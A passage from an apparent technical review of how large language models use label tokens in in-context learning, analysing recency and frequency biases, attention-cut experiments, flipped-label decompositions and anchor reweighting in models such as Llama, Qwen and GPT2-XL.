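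*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* traces the bias to how models represent the reviews. Cho and colleagues placed the same review after different numbers of demonstrations and compared the vectors at its colon in layer 24. The vectors were more alike when the positions were closer together, whether the reviews were the same or different. They attribute this to the line breaks and colons that separate demonstrations, which also mark position, so tokens with similar numbers of these markers before them have similar vectors. A late label token would then resemble the last colon partly because of its position, and so would receive more attention.

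The measurements support the first half of this explanation better than the second, because they compare colons with other colons rather than label tokens with the last colon. They also use the full vectors, and an attention head whose subspace leaves out the positional part would not have the bias.

Yu and Ananiadou instead attribute much of the bias to the attention score, which depends on position as well as content. They moved the last two demonstrations to the front of the prompt. This reduced attention to "foo", which had been last, in the heads that promote "foo", and increased attention to "bar" in the heads that promote "bar". When they removed the positional term from these heads' scores, attention shifted from the later label tokens to the earlier ones.

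The two orders still gave different results after this change. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining difference to lower layers, where the last colon may already have gathered more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones. This part of their explanation is close to Cho and colleagues', but it concerns the information the last colon gathers rather than how positions resemble one another, which is Cho and colleagues' focus.

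Gao and Gao found a bias of this kind in Qwen, along with heads that counteract it. The readers' scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label token to the last, which gives the last one about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention for the same content. Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, lower the probability of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao removed these heads, the model favored whichever label came last, and the average margin rose by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), compared with 0.22 when they removed 24 random heads. In Llama, removing a similar set of 24 heads raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

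These heads must do more than correct for recency. If they only lowered the last label by one nat, and the last label were correct in half of the prompts, removing them would raise the margin by one nat in that half and lower it by one nat in the other, so the average would not change. The large average increase suggests that they suppress the correct label more than the wrong one. This would make sense if they suppress any label that the model is about to copy, as Gao and Gao also suggest.

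For the same reason, an average margin can hide recency bias. Gao and Gao report that reordering twelve demonstrations left Qwen's average margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts. Those shifts are larger than the average margin, so order can easily determine the answer to a single prompt.

In all three studies, the last position tends to attend more to later label tokens. The studies are compatible because a bias could enter through the vectors and grow in the attention scores, and other heads could then counteract it. How much each part contributes in the same model is still an open question.

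One could separate the first two explanations by changing the position used to compute an attention score while keeping the label token's vector fixed. The positional term would be responsible if attention followed the assigned position, and the representation would be responsible if attention stayed with the vector. If Cho and colleagues are right, adding line breaks should also matter more than adding the same number of ordinary words. To measure the third part, one could remove the opposing heads after correcting the readers' scores. Removing them should then have little effect if they only offset recency.

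It is also unclear how the opposing heads arise. Gao and Gao expected that fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations, where recency bias lowers accuracy, would strengthen these heads. After 400 steps, removing the heads raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after fine-tuning on shorter prompts. The readers became about three times as important in both cases.

### Why frequent labels have an advantage

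Models also tend to choose the label that appears most often in the prompt. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the many heads that attend to label tokens without matching the reviews. If such a head spreads its attention evenly over three "Positive" tokens and one "Negative" token, three quarters of what it copies favours "Positive", whatever the query text contains. Each head may contribute little, but they all favour the same label.

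Heads that do match can have the same bias. If the query text is a complaint and a head gives the one "Negative" token twice the weight of each of the three "Positive" tokens, "Negative" still receives only two fifths of the head's attention to labels. Qwen's readers typically give a matching label 1.2 to 1.5 times the weight of a non-matching one, so even a three-to-two majority for the other label could cancel the difference. Adding readers doesn't remove the bias, because the label counts affect all of them the same way.

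Yu and Ananiadou tested this by removing one of two "foo" demonstrations. Total attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. But a head's attention weights must sum to one, so this would happen in any head whose other scores stayed the same. The result shows that label counts affect attention, but it gives little evidence of how much of the model's bias comes from these heads.

*BiasICL* (2025) found a similar preference in models that classify medical images. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the share of positive predictions rose almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. Copying labels equally from all the demonstrations would produce a roughly linear trend, but other mechanisms could too.

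Gao and Gao suggest that another source is a bias in Qwen's late MLPs towards the label that has appeared most often. But their twelve-demonstration prompts contain six of each label, so they can't test the claim.

### Correcting the two biases

Yu and Ananiadou tried to correct the frequency bias by strengthening the rarer label. In the twelve heads they had identified, they took the output from the rarer label's tokens, scaled it by 0.03 times the ratio of the larger label count to the smaller, and added the result to the model's final vector. With three "bar" labels and two "foo" labels, the scaling factor would be 0.045. The method needs only the label counts and a single constant, unlike methods that learn a weight for each label token.

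For recency bias, they removed the positional term from the attention scores in the same heads and recalculated the outputs. They measured the effect as the standard deviation of accuracy over four orders of the demonstrations. For frequency bias, they added up the changes in accuracy after removing one "foo" or one "bar" demonstration from a balanced prompt. The table shows averages over five datasets, in percentage points.

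| Bias | Model | Before | After | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Llama-7B | 14 | 10 | 29.1% |
| Frequency | GPT-J | 5 | 4 | 14.9% |
| Recency | Llama-7B | 31 | 24 | 23.4% |
| Recency | GPT-J | 38 | 34 | 10.6% |

Yu and Ananiadou summarize these results as reductions of 22% and 17%, so most of both biases remains. On one dataset of financial news, the frequency correction made GPT-J more sensitive to the missing demonstration, increasing the change from 4 to 6 points. The correct answer in the frequency test was always "foo". A fuller test would include both answers and report overall accuracy, since a correction can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

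The recency correction had a larger effect on attention than on accuracy. The standard deviation of attention across the four orders fell by 40.1% in Llama's corrected heads and 37.7% in GPT-J's, well above the reductions in the table. Much of the bias must therefore come from the vectors that these heads receive or from heads that Yu and Ananiadou did not correct.

Calibration can correct the bias without locating it. It estimates the model's preference from a prompt with no query text and subtracts that preference from the prediction. Cho and colleagues write that calibration can remove both biases, but it does not remove every effect of the labels in a prompt. *In-Context Fixation* reports an effect of 40 percentage points after calibration, which comes from the set of labels shown, not from the most frequent one.

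## How much of the prediction depends on label tokens

The number, order and content of label tokens can all sway an answer, but these effects don't show how much of a model's accuracy depends on reading the tokens. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* comes closest to measuring this. Cho and colleagues cut attention connections in Llama 3 8B and checked how many answers were still correct.

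### Cutting one kind of connection at a time

The researchers cut each kind of connection in the lowest quarter, half or three quarters of the layers, or in all of them. Each prompt had four randomly chosen demonstrations, and the accuracies are averages over six datasets with two to six classes each. The intact model labelled 68.55% of the texts correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy after each cut, in percentage points, and its last column shows the change after cutting the same number of random connections.

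| Connection cut | Lowest quarter of layers | Lowest half | Lowest three quarters | All layers | Random cuts, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −4.98 | −15.82 | −23.43 | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| Query text to last colon | −13.87 | −21.10 | −24.74 | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| Colon to its label token | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.39 | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| Label tokens to last colon | −5.14 | −10.03 | −11.36 | −10.22 | −0.06 |

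Demonstrations raised accuracy by 17.90 points, from 50.65% to 68.55%. Cutting the connections from the label tokens to the last colon lowered accuracy by 10.22 points, or about 57% of that gain. Cutting the connections from the colons to their labels removed 19% of the gain.

Cutting the connections from the demonstration texts to their colons lowers accuracy by 30.60 points. That is 171% of the 17.90 points gained from the demonstrations, so the ratio can't be read as a share of the gain. The model's accuracy falls to about 38%, well below its accuracy without demonstrations and not far above the 32.50% expected from guessing. It can still copy labels from the prompt, but it has lost most of its basis for choosing among them. The 12.70 points lost beyond the gain measure how far the demonstrations mislead the model once their texts are cut off.

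The random cuts are a weak comparison for the label tokens. A prompt of 200 tokens has 19,900 connections between different tokens, and only 199 of them end at the last colon, so four random cuts will usually miss it. Cutting the last colon's attention to four ordinary words from the demonstrations would be a harder test.

Wang and colleagues placed the reading of label tokens in deep layers, but cutting only the lowest quarter of layers causes half of the loss in Llama. Extending the cut to the top quarter restores about a point. In early layers, the last colon may pick up which labels are permitted, and later layers may use that information. The pattern does not hold in Falcon 7B, where cutting the lowest quarter raised accuracy by 3.32 points, although the random cuts there varied too widely for this to mean much.

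### Why 57% is not a share of the work

Falcon 7B shows the problem with expressing the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the gain from demonstrations. Its accuracy is 60.99% without demonstrations and 65.27% with four, a gain of 4.28 points. Cutting the connections from the label tokens to the last colon lowers accuracy by 5.92 points, which would be 138% of the gain.

One reason is that the cut removes harmful copying along with useful copying. If classes were equally common, about a quarter of the prompts across the six datasets would lack the correct label. On such prompts, the cut raises accuracy by 23 points in Llama and 29 in Falcon. Since Llama still loses 10.22 points overall, the cut must lower its accuracy by about 21 points on prompts that contain the correct label. The same calculation gives a drop of about 18 points for Falcon. These estimates are rough, because the classes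 are not equally common and the gain probably differs between datasets. But they suggest that the two models depend on label tokens to a similar degree when there is a correct label to copy.

Routes can also replace each other. Suppose a model has two routes from the demonstrations to the answer, and either one alone would provide 90% of the gain. Cutting either route alone removes 10% of the gain, so the separate losses add up to 20%, but cutting both removes all of it.

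The cut also removes only direct connections. A word in the query text can still attend to "Positive" and pass that information to the last colon, so the label tokens may matter more than the 10.22 points suggest.

However, some of the 10.22 points may come from learning which answers are permitted, not from the content that label tokens have gathered. Separating the two would require blocking everything that enters the label tokens from the demonstrations, in all layers, while keeping the connections from the label tokens to the last colon. The table doesn't include this test. Wang and colleagues' isolation experiment blocked this flow only at the two ends of the model. Cutting the step from colon to label is the closest alternative, but label tokens can still get information directly from the words of the review, as they do through the writer heads in Qwen.

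### Answers that don't need a label token

Llama 3 8B still labels 58.33% of the texts correctly when its direct access to the label tokens is cut. This is nearly eight points more than it gets without demonstrations. Cho and colleagues describe several routes that could explain this.

One way the model can predict a label is called direct decoding. By the middle layers, the last colon has a representation of the query text, and the rest of the model can turn this into a word such as "Negative" without using the demonstrations. The model must do something like this when it has no demonstrations. Demonstrations can still improve the representation of the query text, which would raise accuracy without the model copying any labels.

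The class is available early and in a simple form. In Llama 3 70B, a centroid classifier applied to the last colon after layer 34 of 80 reached 84.27% accuracy, compared with 66.19% for the full model's predictions. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from 256 labelled examples while the model had four. When the researchers applied the model's output matrix at layer 34, accuracy was only 49.29%. The later layers are therefore needed to turn the class into a label word, even if they don't have to identify the class.

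Direct decoding can also introduce a bias, because the vector at the last colon contains information about the colon itself as well as the query text. Replacing every colon with the word "hello" lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on film reviews from 91.60% to 78.91%, and using "positive" instead lowered it to 71.48%. Much of the drop comes from using an ordinary word as a separator, but the further seven-point drop with "positive" suggests that the word's meaning also affects the answer. In Llama 3 8B, separators whose initial vectors favoured one label also shifted the final prediction towards that label, and calibration removed this effect.

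Information can also reach the last colon from earlier colons. In a prompt with four demonstrations, the fourth colon comes after three complete demonstrations and the fourth review, so the model has already predicted a label for that review. At the last colon, the model can use this prediction instead of the actual label that follows the fourth colon. Cutting all connections between colons lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 1.56 points, so this route seems to be minor, at least when the others are intact.

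### Template tokens and the range of answers

*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested more kinds of token. It divided the demonstrations into content words, stopwords (which it defined to include punctuation) and template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:". After the model had processed the whole prompt as usual, the researchers restricted which of the resulting vectors the query text and the last position could attend to. An instruction and the label tokens stayed visible whenever demonstrations were present. The table shows average accuracy on six classification datasets with four demonstrations.

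| Visible to the query | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, no demonstrations | 36.0% | 53.3% | 59.5% |
| Instruction, labels, content words | 37.9% | 39.2% | 49.5% |
| Instruction, labels, stopwords | 59.4% | 63.0% | 77.9% |
| Instruction, labels, template tokens | 67.3% | 71.4% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 7B reached 70.7% with everything visible, so the labels and template tokens together preserve nearly all of its accuracy. The query gains almost nothing from direct access to the content words, but the model still uses them, because the template tokens had already processed the articles before the restriction took effect. Bai and colleagues give evidence that template tokens gather information from the content words. This evidence agrees well with the large effect of cutting the demonstration texts off from their colons in Llama 3, since the colon before each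 label is a template token.

The experiment shows that label tokens are not enough for accurate prediction, but it can't show what they contribute on their own, because it has no condition in which the query can attend only to them and the instruction. With labels and content words visible, Llama 2 7B classified only 0.9% of news articles correctly in a four-class task, where guessing would give about 25%. Presumably it was producing words that were not permitted labels. Cho and colleagues compare only the permitted labels, so their accuracies would not reflect such a failure. The template tokens in the table may therefore matter partly because they keep the model answering in the right format.

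Results on DBPedia show more clearly how far demonstrations can help without supplying the answer. The dataset has 14 classes, and four demonstrations can cover at most four of them. If the classes are equally common, at most 29% of the test texts have a label that appears in the demonstrations. Llama 2 7B nevertheless labelled 66.7% correctly, compared with 6.4% without demonstrations. It must therefore have correctly labelled at least 38% of the texts without their label appearing in any demonstration. The model could have taken those labels from the instruction or its training, but it could not have copied them from a label token.

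Models may also identify the possible answers and select one at different depths. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a trained probe to decode the intermediate vectors of four models on tasks with four demonstrations. The valid answers rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined which one the model predicted.

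They checked this with activation patching in Pythia-6.9B. They copied the vector at the last position from a film-review prompt into a multiple-choice prompt, one layer at a time. After patching an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but after patching a later layer, it answered the multiple-choice question with "positive" or "negative". The set of possible answers was therefore fixed at the last position by that later layer. The patch doesn't show which tokens supplied this set, because it replaces the combined result of everything the last position has read.

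*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* associates recognizing the set of labels with attention heads that attend to the demonstrations' label tokens, and learning the mapping with heads that attend mostly to the query text. The label-recognition heads overlapped more across seven datasets than the mapping heads did. If this division is right, cutting the last colon off from the label tokens partly removes information about which answers are allowed, as well as any content those tokens have gathered.

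### Wrong labels and flipped labels

Changing the labels is an older way to test whether a model uses them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the label of every demonstration with a random one from the permitted set. They tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two methods of scoring answers, and usually used 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

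Making every label wrong lowered performance more. GPT-J lost almost 10 points in classification but still did better than it did without demonstrations. Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from another source, while keeping the labels random, lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the format.

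This is easy to explain by direct decoding, but hard to explain if the model mainly copies the label of the most similar demonstration. If a model already associates complaints with "negative", the demonstrations only have to establish that "negative" is a permitted answer. Label denoising, in which a conflicting label word partly cancels a review's content, may reduce the damage further.

The small average loss calls for caution for two reasons. In a task with two classes, about half of random labels are correct. Also, three of the models, when scored in the usual way, were not significantly better than guessing on many of the datasets even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose. The results are for models from 2022 and earlier, and newer models may treat wrong labels differently.

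Flipped labels are a stricter test because they follow a consistent rule that contradicts the meaning of the words. For example, every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Gao and Gao recount that Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, found that only large models follow such a rule, while small models kept answering according to what the label words mean.

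### Separating demonstrations from word meaning

Gao and Gao used flipped labels to divide the margin into two parts. They wrote the same prompt once with natural labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food, and once with these labels exchanged. In both versions, the correct answer is the one that follows the demonstrations. Word meaning supports this answer in the natural version and opposes it in the flipped one. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning, then

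$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P,$$

so $R$ is half the sum of the two margins and $P$ is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives $R = 2.87$ and $P = 2.52$. SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 also had two parts of similar size. With natural labels, then, slightly more than half of the margin comes from the demonstrated mapping.

That half resembles the 57% for Llama 3 8B, but the similarity means little, because one figure splits log-probabilities in prompts with twelve demonstrations and the other splits accuracy in prompts with four. $R$ also includes everything the model learns from the mapping by any route, while the connection cuts concern one particular route. Demonstrations can also strengthen $P$ by clarifying the task, so $P$ does not represent what the model would do without them.

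The division assumes that the demonstrations contribute the same amount in both versions. Suppose word meaning contributes 2 nats, while the demonstrations contribute 3 nats with natural labels and 2 with flipped ones, perhaps because the conflicting words interfere with the stored classes. The margins are then 5 and 0, and the formula gives 2.5 nats for both parts. If flipped labels weaken the demonstrations, the formula therefore counts part of that loss as word meaning.

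$P$ depends much less on the heads that read label tokens. Removing most of the MLPs at the last position made the prediction worse by 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 nats with arbitrary ones. Much of the association between a text and a meaningful label therefore seems to depend on these MLPs. Arbitrary labels have no such association, so label tokens should matter more in Gao and Gao's experiments, which use them, than in Cho and colleagues' experiments, which use ordinary labels.

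The balance between the two parts changes with model size. The table gives the results for the Qwen3 base models, in nats.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows demonstrations, $R$ | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning, $P$ | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
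| $P/R$ | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. When the labels are flipped, the two parts cancel almost exactly in the smallest model, and in the largest the part that follows the demonstrations is greater by about a nat. The ability to follow flipped labels can therefore appear gradually as this difference grows, without a new mechanism in the larger models.

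Gao and Gao attribute part of the shift to heads that suppress word meaning. They removed heads one at a time and added up the effects of those whose removal increased $P$. The total rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. But they tested 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, and testing more heads tends to produce a larger total. Between models with the same number of tested heads, the total rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 nats. The change in the margins is much better established than this explanation for it.

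Instruction tuning raised both parts. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, $R$ was 7.30 and $P$ was 6.75, and their ratio was nearly the same as in the base model. Gao and Gao had expected only the influence of word meaning to grow.

### Keeping only the named heads

Another test keeps a chosen set of components and removes the rest, rather than removing one and measuring the loss. Gao and Gao did this at the target position of Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. They kept the late MLPs and 67 heads to which they had assigned a role, including heads that read label tokens and heads that encode the query text, and replaced the output of every other head at that position. The rest of the prompt, including the label tokens, ran normally.

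The result depends on what replaces the missing outputs. The replacement can be each head's average output over ordinary text, its average over prompts with the same pair of labels, or its output on another such prompt, which is called resampling. The table shows the remaining margins in nats. The larger sets include heads that Gao and Gao added after testing heads one at a time.

| Heads kept | Replacement for the others | Labels like "foo" and "bar" | Rare words as labels |
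|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 67 | average over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| 79 | resampled | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 79 | average over matched prompts | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 189 | resampled | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 | average over matched prompts | 1.48 | 2.76 |

The test can't distinguish between sets of heads when it replaces the other heads' outputs with averages from ordinary text. Keeping 67 random heads, or none, gave about the same margin as keeping the named ones. The averages were so unlike the heads' outputs in a few-shot prompt that the later layers could not properly use the vectors they received.

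With matched replacements, the 79 named heads preserve between half and three quarters of the margin, depending on the labels and the method. A random set of similar size preserves almost none of it.

Gao and Gao matched the prompts incorrectly in their first version. They had stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and they took replacements from the next prompt in the list, which was often the same prompt with another pair of arbitrary labels. The replacements therefore contained information about the right answer, and the 79 heads appeared to exceed the intact margin by 0.49 nats on labels such as "foo" and "bar". With the correct replacements, they fell 0.28 nats short. In the experiment with natural labels, the next prompt had the labels exchanged, which biased the result in the opposite direction.

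Gao and Gao conclude that the 189 named heads alone reproduce the model's behaviour, but those heads give a margin of 1.44 nats, well over twice the normal 0.55. The remaining heads mostly reduce support for the correct answer, so removing them makes the model more confident than it normally is. The result shows that the 189 heads can produce the answer, but it doesn't show that they explain the probability the model normally gives it.

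With natural labels, the result looks more faithful under resampling, which left $R$ within 0.16 nats of its normal 2.87, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Using averages over matched prompts instead raised $R$ by 0.97 nats and $P$ by 2.8. Resampling is harsher here because the other prompt has the opposite answer about half the time, and the replaced heads carry some evidence for that answer.

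None of these results measures how much of the answer comes from label tokens. Since the cut affects only heads at the target position, the retained heads can still read colons, demonstration words and the query text. A more specific test would keep the same heads but limit the reader heads to the label tokens and the attention sink. If the margin hardly changed, the reader heads would need nothing else from the demonstrations.

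### Short texts and few classes

The measurements so far come from a narrow range of prompts. Cho and colleagues used four demonstrations and at most six classes, mostly with single sentences or short news items. Gao and Gao tested base models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly with two classes, short sentences and no more than twelve demonstrations. Bai and colleagues also examined translation and question answering, where there may be no label tokens.

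The number of classes could change the results considerably. With 14 equally common classes and four random demonstrations, the correct label would be missing from about 74% of prompts, and copying from label tokens would usually be harmful. With one demonstration for each class, the correct label would always be present, but so would 13 wrong ones. In longer texts, a colon or label token would also have to condense several paragraphs instead of one sentence. The most informative test would repeat the connection cuts on such prompts with the correct label always present, first with ordinary labels and then with arbitrary ones. The difference between the results would show how much of the model's independence from label tokens comes from the meaning of the label words.

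## Reweighting attention to label tokens and predicting confusions

If attention heads get the answer from label tokens, changing the attention on those tokens should change the answer. Wang and colleagues used this idea to raise the accuracy of GPT2-XL, and a related idea to predict which classes the model would confuse. Both methods start from a comparison between an attention head and logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier.

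### Attention as a classifier

Logistic regression describes a text by a vector of features $x$ and assumes that the log-ratio of two class probabilities is linear in those features. With class $C$ as the reference,

$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=i)}{\Pr(Y=C)} = \beta_0^i + \beta_i \cdot x .$$

The coefficients $\beta_i$ determine how much each feature counts towards class $i$. The intercept $\beta_0^i$ is a bias towards class $i$ that does not depend on the text.

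Wang and colleagues treat a head's attention from the last colon to a label token as an estimate of that label's probability. If $q$ is the query vector at the last colon and $k_i$ the key vector at the token for label $i$, the attention weight $A_i$ is $\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_h})$ divided by a sum that is the same for every label token. The sum cancels when we divide one weight by another:

$$\log\frac{A_i}{A_C} = (k_i - k_C)\cdot\frac{q}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

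This is a logistic regression with $q/\sqrt{d_h}$ as the features and the difference between two label keys as the coefficients. The features come from the query text and the coefficients from the demonstrations. On this view, the demonstrations give the head a ready-made classifier without an intercept.

The first step is the weak point because it equates attention with probability, and the AUC-ROC of about 0.8 in deep layers supports only a loose connection between the two.

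### Adding the intercept

Anchor reweighting supplies the missing intercept by multiplying the attention to each label token by a learned factor:

$$\hat A_i = \exp(\beta_0^i)\, A_i .$$

Suppose a head's attention weights for the complaint about flat jokes are 0.15 on "Positive" and 0.10 on "Negative". With $\beta_0 = -0.3$ for "Positive" and $+0.3$ for "Negative", the weights are multiplied by 0.74 and 1.35 and become 0.11 and 0.135, so "Negative" now has the larger weight. The same factors apply to every review. For a review with clear praise, weights of 0.24 and 0.06 become 0.18 and 0.08, and "Positive" still has the larger weight. The larger weight moves from "Positive" to "Negative" only if the original ratio of "Positive" to "Negative" was between 1 and 1.82.

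The multiplication comes after the softmax, so the head's weights no longer have to sum to one. If both factors are 2, the head copies twice as much from both labels without reducing its attention to other tokens. Reweighting can therefore make a whole head more or less influential, which an ordinary intercept cannot do. *Hyper-ICL* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, instead learns corrections to the scores before the softmax, with a strength that depends on the query.

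Each head in each layer has a separate factor for each class. GPT2-XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so it needs 2,400 factors for two classes and 7,200 for the six question types in TREC. This is far fewer than the model's 1.5 billion weights, which stay fixed, but many more than the number of training examples. Wang and colleagues put one labelled example per class in the prompt and trained the factors on four more per class, so for film reviews they trained 2,400 factors on eight reviews. They used gradient descent on the classification loss, processing one example at a time and making ten passes through the examples.

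The table shows the accuracies they reported in 2023, averaged over five random seeds.

| GPT2-XL | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28% | 57.56% | 73.32% | 15.44% | 51.90% |
| Five demonstrations per class (three for AGNews) | 64.75% | 60.40% | 52.52% | 9.80% | 46.87% |
| One demonstration per class, reweighted | 90.07% | 60.92% | 81.94% | 41.64% | 68.64% |

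The five-demonstration prompts are a fair comparison in one respect, because they use as many labelled examples as reweighting does, except on AGNews, where longer prompts did not fit. Reweighting did much better than these prompts on three of the datasets, but hardly better on TREC. The film review and dialogue datasets account for over four fifths of the total gain.

### A better reading of labels or a corrected bias?

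Wang and colleagues take the improvement as further evidence that anchors play a crucial role. But any method that trains on labelled examples may improve accuracy, and neither of their baselines involves training. The improvement could also come from correcting a constant preference for some labels.

The EmoC baseline accuracy of 15.44% makes this a serious possibility. If the four classes were equally common, a model that gave the same answer to every dialogue would score 25%, so bias alone would not explain the lower score. It easily could if the test set were unbalanced. For example, if 80% of the dialogues belonged to the class "Others" and the model never chose it, accuracy could not exceed 20%, and making "Others" more likely would help. Wang and colleagues do not report how common each class is.

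A bias toward one label could also lower a model's accuracy on film reviews even if it ranks them correctly. Suppose each review's score is the model's log-probability of "Positive" minus that of "Negative", and two unfavourable reviews score 0.2 and 0.5 while two favourable ones score 1.5 and 2.0. The model labels all four "Positive" and gets half of them right. Subtracting 1 from every score, which is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0 to 1, corrects both mistakes.

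This explanation is more plausible if GPT2-XL keeps the class in a label token's keys and the label in its values, as Gao and Gao found for Qwen3-4B. Multiplying the attention to "Positive" by a factor would then leave the match between the texts unchanged and mainly adjust how strongly the head promotes that word. Training could still improve the ranking by strengthening heads that match well and weakening heads that respond to something irrelevant, such as genre.

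Output calibration corrects the same kind of preference at the end of the model. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) describes three common versions. Contextual calibration estimates the preference from an empty query, domain calibration from random words in the dataset, and batch calibration from the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled queries. If the model gives label $i$ a probability of $c_i$ for an empty query, dividing its later probabilities $p_i$ by $c_i$ gives

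$$\log\frac{p_i/c_i}{p_C/c_C} = \log\frac{p_i}{p_C} - \log\frac{c_i}{c_C} .$$

The last term is constant, so calibration adds an intercept to the final answer, whereas reweighting adds one to every head. For example, if the model gives "Positive" a probability of 70% with no review and 60% after a complaint, calibration lowers the 60% to about 39%.

Wang and colleagues did not compare reweighting with calibration. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied contextual calibration to GPT2-XL with four demonstrations. Accuracy on SST-2 rose only from 67.87% to 68.16%, and average accuracy over eight datasets fell from 50.13% to 48.07%. Nearly all of that fall came from a 15-point drop on one dataset of financial news.

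This counts against the idea that any simple correction would have matched the 29-point gain on film reviews. It isn't conclusive, because an empty query can give a poor estimate of the model's bias towards particular labels on real reviews, and the financial news result suggests how large the error can be. An intercept fitted to labelled examples might do much better.

One control would be to train a single constant per class on the same four extra examples per class and add it to the final log-probabilities. If this brought GPT2-XL close to 90% accuracy on film reviews, reweighting would mostly be a bias correction. Another control would train the same number of factors on attention to other tokens, such as the colons. If those factors worked equally well, the gain would be little evidence that label tokens in particular matter. Comparing the AUC-ROC of the model's scores before and after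 reweighting would also help. With two classes and fixed demonstrations, a constant shift cannot change this value, so any increase would show that the model had become better at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

*TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, applies contextual and batch calibration to check whether known label biases explain a model's lopsided predictions.

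### Distances between label keys

The logistic-regression formula also suggests which classes a model is likely to confuse. If the difference between the keys at two label tokens is close to zero, no query vector can make the head attend much more to one than the other. Wang and colleagues therefore used distances between label keys to predict which TREC classes GPT2-XL would confuse.

A plain distance would be misleading, because two keys may differ in a direction in which query vectors hardly vary. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues collected the query vectors at the last position for the test questions, subtracted their mean, and found the ten perpendicular directions $v_m$ in which they varied most. With $\sigma_m$ for the standard deviation along direction $m$, each key becomes a vector $\hat k$ with the components

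$$\hat k_m = \sigma_m\, v_m\cdot k ,$$

and the predicted score for classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat k_i - \hat k_j\rVert}{\max_{s\neq t}\lVert \hat k_s - \hat k_t\rVert} .$$

A score near 0 predicts that the model will confuse the two classes, and a score of 1 marks the pair that should be easiest to separate.

Suppose query vectors have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. If the keys for "Entity" and "Description" differ by 0.1 in the first direction and 3 in the second, their scaled distance is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.3^2}$, or 0.36. If the keys for "Person" and "Location" differ by 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, their scaled distance is 2. The head can therefore hardly separate "Entity" from "Description", even though their keys are farther apart before scaling.

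It follows from the formula for $\log(A_i/A_C)$ that the scaled distance, with all directions included, is proportional to the standard deviation across questions of a head's log attention ratio between the two labels. A short distance means that this ratio is about the same for every question. The ratio varies more when the distance is long, but not necessarily according to which label is correct. For example, a head whose attention to "Person" and "Location" depended on the length of the question would also produce a long distance.

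To measure the actual confusion between two classes, Wang and colleagues took the test questions from either class, rescaled the model's probabilities for the two classes to sum to one, and calculated the AUC-ROC against the correct labels. Like the scaled distance, this measure is unaffected by a constant preference for one label. They used all 500 TREC test questions and one demonstration per class.

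Wang and colleagues judged the match by comparing two heatmaps, without giving a correlation coefficient or an error rate. The distances correctly predicted that "Description" and "Entity" would be the most confused of the fifteen pairs, and were reasonably accurate for the pairs of either category with "Abbreviation". The predicted heatmap looked much the same with anywhere from 5 to 200 directions. They call the correlation high, but a rank correlation over the fifteen pairs, repeated for several sets of demonstrations, would have made the claim testable. They also don't specify which heads and layers the keys came from, which matters because heads differ so much in what they match.

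Even a close match would not show that similar keys cause the errors. Questions about entities and descriptions often resemble each other ("What is a caldera?" could ask for either), so a model might represent the two classes similarly in both the demonstrations and the queries. To test whether the keys cause the errors, one could move the "Entity" key away from the "Description" key in the relevant directions, leave the query vectors unchanged, and check whether the confusion decreases.

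### Finding and tuning the heads that read labels

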